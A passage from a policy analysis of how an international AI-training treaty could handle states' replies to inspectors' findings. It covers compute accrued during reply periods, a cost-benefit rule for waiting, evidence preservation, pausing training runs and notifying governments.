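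Asking the operator a short question could resolve most of those alarms. An answer such as "We tested the backup generators on Tuesday" is easy to check against a maintenance record. The proposal includes no such step, although it explicitly leaves open how to set the triggers. An inspectorate that asked first would have to decide whether to visit even when the answer seemed good, because an operator who learned which answers prevented a visit could prepare them in advance. Visiting in a random share of these cases would make that harder.

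The inspectorate would also need staff who could judge the state's answers, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a difficulty in recruiting them. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that could not hire people who understood large training runs would be more likely to mistake a weather simulation for one, and less able to recognise a good explanation from the state.

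## How long a reply may hold up a finding about AI training

States have days or weeks to reply to findings from chemical inspections, because they need time to find their records and inspectors need time to check them. An AI data centre runs day and night, so a breach that continues during the reply period can grow very large in that time.

### How much computing fits into a reply

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and its developer gets 35% of that speed, as in the invented case of the missing chips. In one day it performs:

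100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is three times the limit for a new model in MIRI's draft treaty, which the cluster would pass in about eight hours.

The 35% may be too low. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists an H100's peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and reports reaching 56% of that peak in its own training runs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips. At 55%, the cluster would do about 1.6 times as much computation as at 35%.

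The largest cluster in September 2024 had 100,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the record has since doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the Memphis site of that name at the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s, or 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At half that speed, to match the 16-bit figure above, and again assuming 35% use, the site could perform 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a day and pass MIRI's limit in about 43 minutes.

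| Time allowed | What the deadline is for | FLOP on 100,000 chips | FLOP at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Letting inspectors in, under MIRI's draft | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 5 days | Answering a concern, under MIRI's draft | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 10 days | Answering another state's question, under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 20 days | Sending the state a draft after a chemical challenge inspection | 6 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^26 |
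| 30 days | Finishing the report on that inspection | 9 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 90 days | Answering the OPCW's questions about a declaration | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |

The last column is an upper estimate, because three companies share Colossus 2 and a whole site is rarely used for one training run. Even a tenth of that estimate would pass MIRI's limit within eight hours.

The same deadline also allows some countries much more computing than others. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In 30 days, Horinger could perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with about 10^27 at Colossus 2.

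Smaller clusters would take longer to reach MIRI's limit. In the invented case, the 2,400 missing chips would need two weeks, and the 300 that remained unexplained would need about 110 days. A treaty could therefore set the reply period by the amount of computing its parties are willing to risk. If that were 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit, a state suspected of hiding 300 chips would have 11 days to reply, and one suspected of hiding 2,400 would have 33 hours. The operator of the 100,000-chip cluster would have 48 minutes, which is too short for a useful reply, so the computing would have to stop while the state answered.

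Inspectors would also have to know which chips were working together. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large training run. A state might then get a long reply period for each site while the run as a whole progressed quickly.

### What a state can do while inspectors wait

Extra days to reply matter most near the end of a training run. Developers train large models for weeks or months, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). If a banned run takes 60 days and inspectors notice it on day 50, a ten-day reply period lets the state finish. If they notice it on day 5, the run is only a quarter done when the reply arrives. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as further training.

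A state can also move the run. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model, so they can go back to the latest one after a fault. An operator could use a checkpoint to resume training in another building with suitable chips. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A portable drive can hold that much, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in 11 minutes.

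Deleting logs takes even less time. An honest operator may also lose them if its system automatically overwrites old entries, and may then be unable to show that a suspicious job was a weather simulation.

Nuclear inspectors can often wait longer for an answer than inspectors of AI training can. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Inspectors may still find traces of them months or years later, as they did at Turquzabad and Yongbyon. But a chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. Inspectors may be able to tell from electricity bills that the machines ran, but not what they computed.

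Digital evidence has the advantage that an operator can copy a log exactly, in seconds, and keep both copies. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, checking AI hardware would be no harder than the problems governments overcame in nuclear arms control. The preparations he recommends include a way to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. If chips kept their own trusted record of what they had done, a slow reply would put less evidence at risk, though the training run could still finish in the meantime.

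### When waiting is worthwhile

Waiting for a reply makes sense if the false findings it prevents would do more harm than the extra days of a real breach. For a wait of T days, that means:

(1 − p) × e × F > p × c × T

Suspending a finding while the state replies is worthwhile as long as the expected benefit of the reply is greater than the expected harm of waiting. The expected benefit is (1 − p) × e × F, where p is the chance that the breach is real, e is the chance that a reply would expose a false finding, and F is the harm a false finding does. The expected harm of each day's wait is p × c, where c is the harm a real breach does each day. The longest worthwhile wait, in days, is therefore (1 − p) × e × F divided by p × c.

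Suppose e is 0.6, F is 100 and c is 2, so a false finding does as much harm as 50 days of a real breach. Suppose also that freezing the run would cut c to 0.2. Some harm would remain because the state might have copied its work.

| Chance that the breach is real | Longest wait if the run continues | Longest wait if the run is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 days | 2,700 days |
| 50% | 30 days | 300 days |
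| 90% | About 3 days | 33 days |
| 99% | About 7 hours | 3 days |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the time allowed for a reply depends on the strength of the evidence and on whether the breach can continue. At 90%, freezing the run gives the state a month to reply instead of three days. The 2,700 days in the first row are absurd because the rule ignores the harm a freeze does to an honest state.

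The rule also treats e as fixed, although the chance of exposing a mistake depends on how long the state has to reply. Suppose a wrongly accused state has a 50% chance of proving its innocence within five days and a 60% chance within thirty. If there is a 50% chance that the breach is real, a five-day wait brings a benefit of 25 and a loss of 5, while a thirty-day wait brings a benefit of 30 and a loss of 30. The rule gives the longest wait that is still worthwhile, but the best deadline is usually much shorter.

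Nobody can measure p, and overconfident inspectors would set it too high. They would then give a state the least time to reply when they were most likely to overlook their own mistake. A treaty could reduce that danger by fixing the reply period in advance for each kind of evidence, such as a failed rerun or a missing chip.

F depends on the consequences of a finding. If a state can correct a false finding a week later with little damage, F is small and there is little reason to hold up the report. If other governments might bomb the data centre, which MIRI's draft allows as a last resort, F is very large. With F at 1,000, the limit at 90% rises from about three days to 33, even without a freeze.

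The daily harm, c, is the hardest to estimate, because it may rise sharply on the day a model is finished. It also depends on what governments fear. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers, one six months behind the other. If the trailing power secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the point where its rival had stopped. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, it would need 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

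By that measure, a reply that took a month early in the pause would not let the weaker power catch up, even though a large cluster could do 90 times the permitted computing in that month. A government that mainly feared losing its lead could therefore allow more time for a reply than one that feared the new model itself.

Gan's model also shows how delays can weaken an agreement before anyone breaks it. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter it, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 14.8 months if a country needs one extra month to respond and 10.9 months if it needs two. Gan presents the payoffs and monitoring costs behind these dates as illustrations. The model assumes that every finding is true, so it includes the harm from delay but not the mistakes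 a reply could correct.

Finally, the rule assumes that governments would act as soon as the reply period ended. They may be much slower, as the Board was in referring Iran to the Security Council. If the deciding body needs two weeks to meet, a state can use that time to reply without delaying a decision.

### Preserving the evidence

When inspectors send an operator a question, they could order it to keep its logs and checkpoints. The operator could also send them a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Inspectors would hold the code without seeing the file's contents.

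This would be a very small burden on an honest state. A hundred copies of the weights of the largest Llama 3 model would take up 81 terabytes, although full checkpoints are larger because they also include data needed to resume training. There is also a nuclear precedent in the IAEA's safeguards rules of 1965, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which require states to keep their records for at least two years.

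The order warns a dishonest operator, who could then alter the logs before making the fingerprints. Operators could avoid this problem by sending fingerprints every day, whether or not anyone suspected them. A fingerprint still would not show that a log was true when the operator wrote it, so inspectors would also need to rerun some of the jobs.

Keeping checkpoints also means keeping a copy of a model that may be banned, and someone could steal it. The state and the inspectorate could encrypt the copy so that opening it requires a key from each.

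### Pausing the run

Engineers often stop and restart large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's team recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, about one every three hours, and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A pause would not normally destroy an honest developer's work, but the developer's chips would stand idle. Colossus 2 cost about $35.8 billion, so over an assumed life of five years, each idle day would waste about $20 million. The loss would be smaller if the chips could do permitted work during the pause, but inspectors would then have to make sure that this work was not training.

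If an accusation alone could trigger a pause, a rival government could exploit the rule. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, and if each brought a five-day pause, the country could lose 100 days of computing at the affected sites. Inspectors should therefore have to confirm a specific mismatch before any pause, and they should stop only the suspected job if they can separate it from the others.

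The waiting rule can include the harm a pause does to an honest state. Suppose that harm is 1 a day, half the daily harm of a real breach. If the breach is real, a pause reduces its harm from 2 a day to 0.2, so a pause is worth ordering only if the chance that the breach is real exceeds about 36%.

Someone must also have the authority to order the pause. Under the IAEA's 1965 rules, the agency may not ask a state to stop operating a nuclear facility unless the Board explicitly decides to do so. A data centre could pass MIRI's limit before a board could meet. One solution would be to borrow the procedure for chemical challenge inspections, so that a pause took effect at once and stayed in force unless the deciding body cancelled it within twelve hours.

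The operator might also ignore the order. Scher and colleagues list, among possible verification methods, chips that the council could disable remotely. These would make a pause enforceable, but they would also give the council's first two members, the United States and China, power over every other country's data centres. Even then, a pause could not stop a run that the operator had already moved to a site the inspectors did not know about.

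### Visiting before asking

Inspectors could enter a site first and ask for an explanation during the visit. Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol already lets IAEA inspectors seek access first if waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit, as long as the state can explain before the agency draws a conclusion.

If inspectors visited before asking questions, an honest state would sometimes have to receive them over something a phone call could have settled. With the 73 false alarms a year in the earlier example, this would be a heavy burden, and operators would have to cover trade secrets at short notice each time. Visiting first therefore makes sense when evidence could disappear quickly, for instance when a supposedly idle cluster is drawing full power. If a serial number is wrong, inspectors can usually ask first.

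MIRI's draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors. During that time, officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. This would stop a technician from walking out with the model weights on a portable drive, whereas a chemist could walk out with a flask during a chemical challenge inspection. But the state could still send the weights out over the network, so inspectors would need to monitor the site's network connections from the start.

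### Telling the deciding body early

An inspectorate could notify the deciding body when it first questions the state, so that governments could prepare while the state replied. Under MIRI's draft, the accused state and the council receive a concern at the same time. If the state needs five days to reply and governments need ten to prepare, doing both at once takes ten days instead of fifteen. In the five days saved, the 100,000-chip cluster would perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

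An honest state might suffer if a government leaked the notice, and governments that had already formed an opinion might give the state's reply less weight. The notice should therefore describe only what the inspectors observed, such as "network traffic at this site was four times the declared level". If the reply settled the matter, the inspectorate should have to tell the same governments just as promptly.

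*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ambiguous findings among the unsolved problems of AI verification. Notifying governments early would mean sending them more of these findings, and some governments would treat any notice as an accusation, however carefully worded. This is a good reason to require a minimum level of evidence before sending a notice.

### A fixed deadline, and what silence means

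A fixed deadline is useful only if the treaty also specifies what happens when the state does not reply. In that case, the report should go forward with a note that the state did not reply. Treating silence as proof of a breach would be quicker, but a small country could then be found in breach because its officials were ill or its network had failed. "We don't know" should count as a reply, because otherwise an honest state would have a reason to invent an explanation.

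A cheating state would probably delay its reply until the deadline. The treaty could discourage this by granting an extension only while the suspected chips were switched off and inspectors could confirm it. An innocent state that needed a month to get receipts from a foreign manufacturer could have the month, but it would have to bear the cost of the idle chips. To make this less unfair, the treaty could require the organisation to share the cost when a reply clears the state.

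### Limiting comments to facts

A treaty on AI training could be stricter than the rules for chemical challenge inspections by letting the inspected state propose changes only to facts in the draft report, such as the number of chips, a date or a serial number. The state could still argue before the deciding body about what those facts mean, but this would not delay the report.

An honest state's best defence may be to dispute an assumption rather than a simple fact. In the earlier example, inspectors assumed that a developer had used 50% of its chips' speed when the true figure was 35%, and so mistook a legal training run for a breach. They might call the 50% a judgement and refuse to discuss it. The state should therefore be able to challenge any number or assumption used in a calculation, as long as it names the line it disputes and supplies evidence for a different figure. A state could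 still disguise a political argument as a correction, and inspectors would have to spend time rejecting it, but they could do so in one sentence and attach the state's comment to the report.
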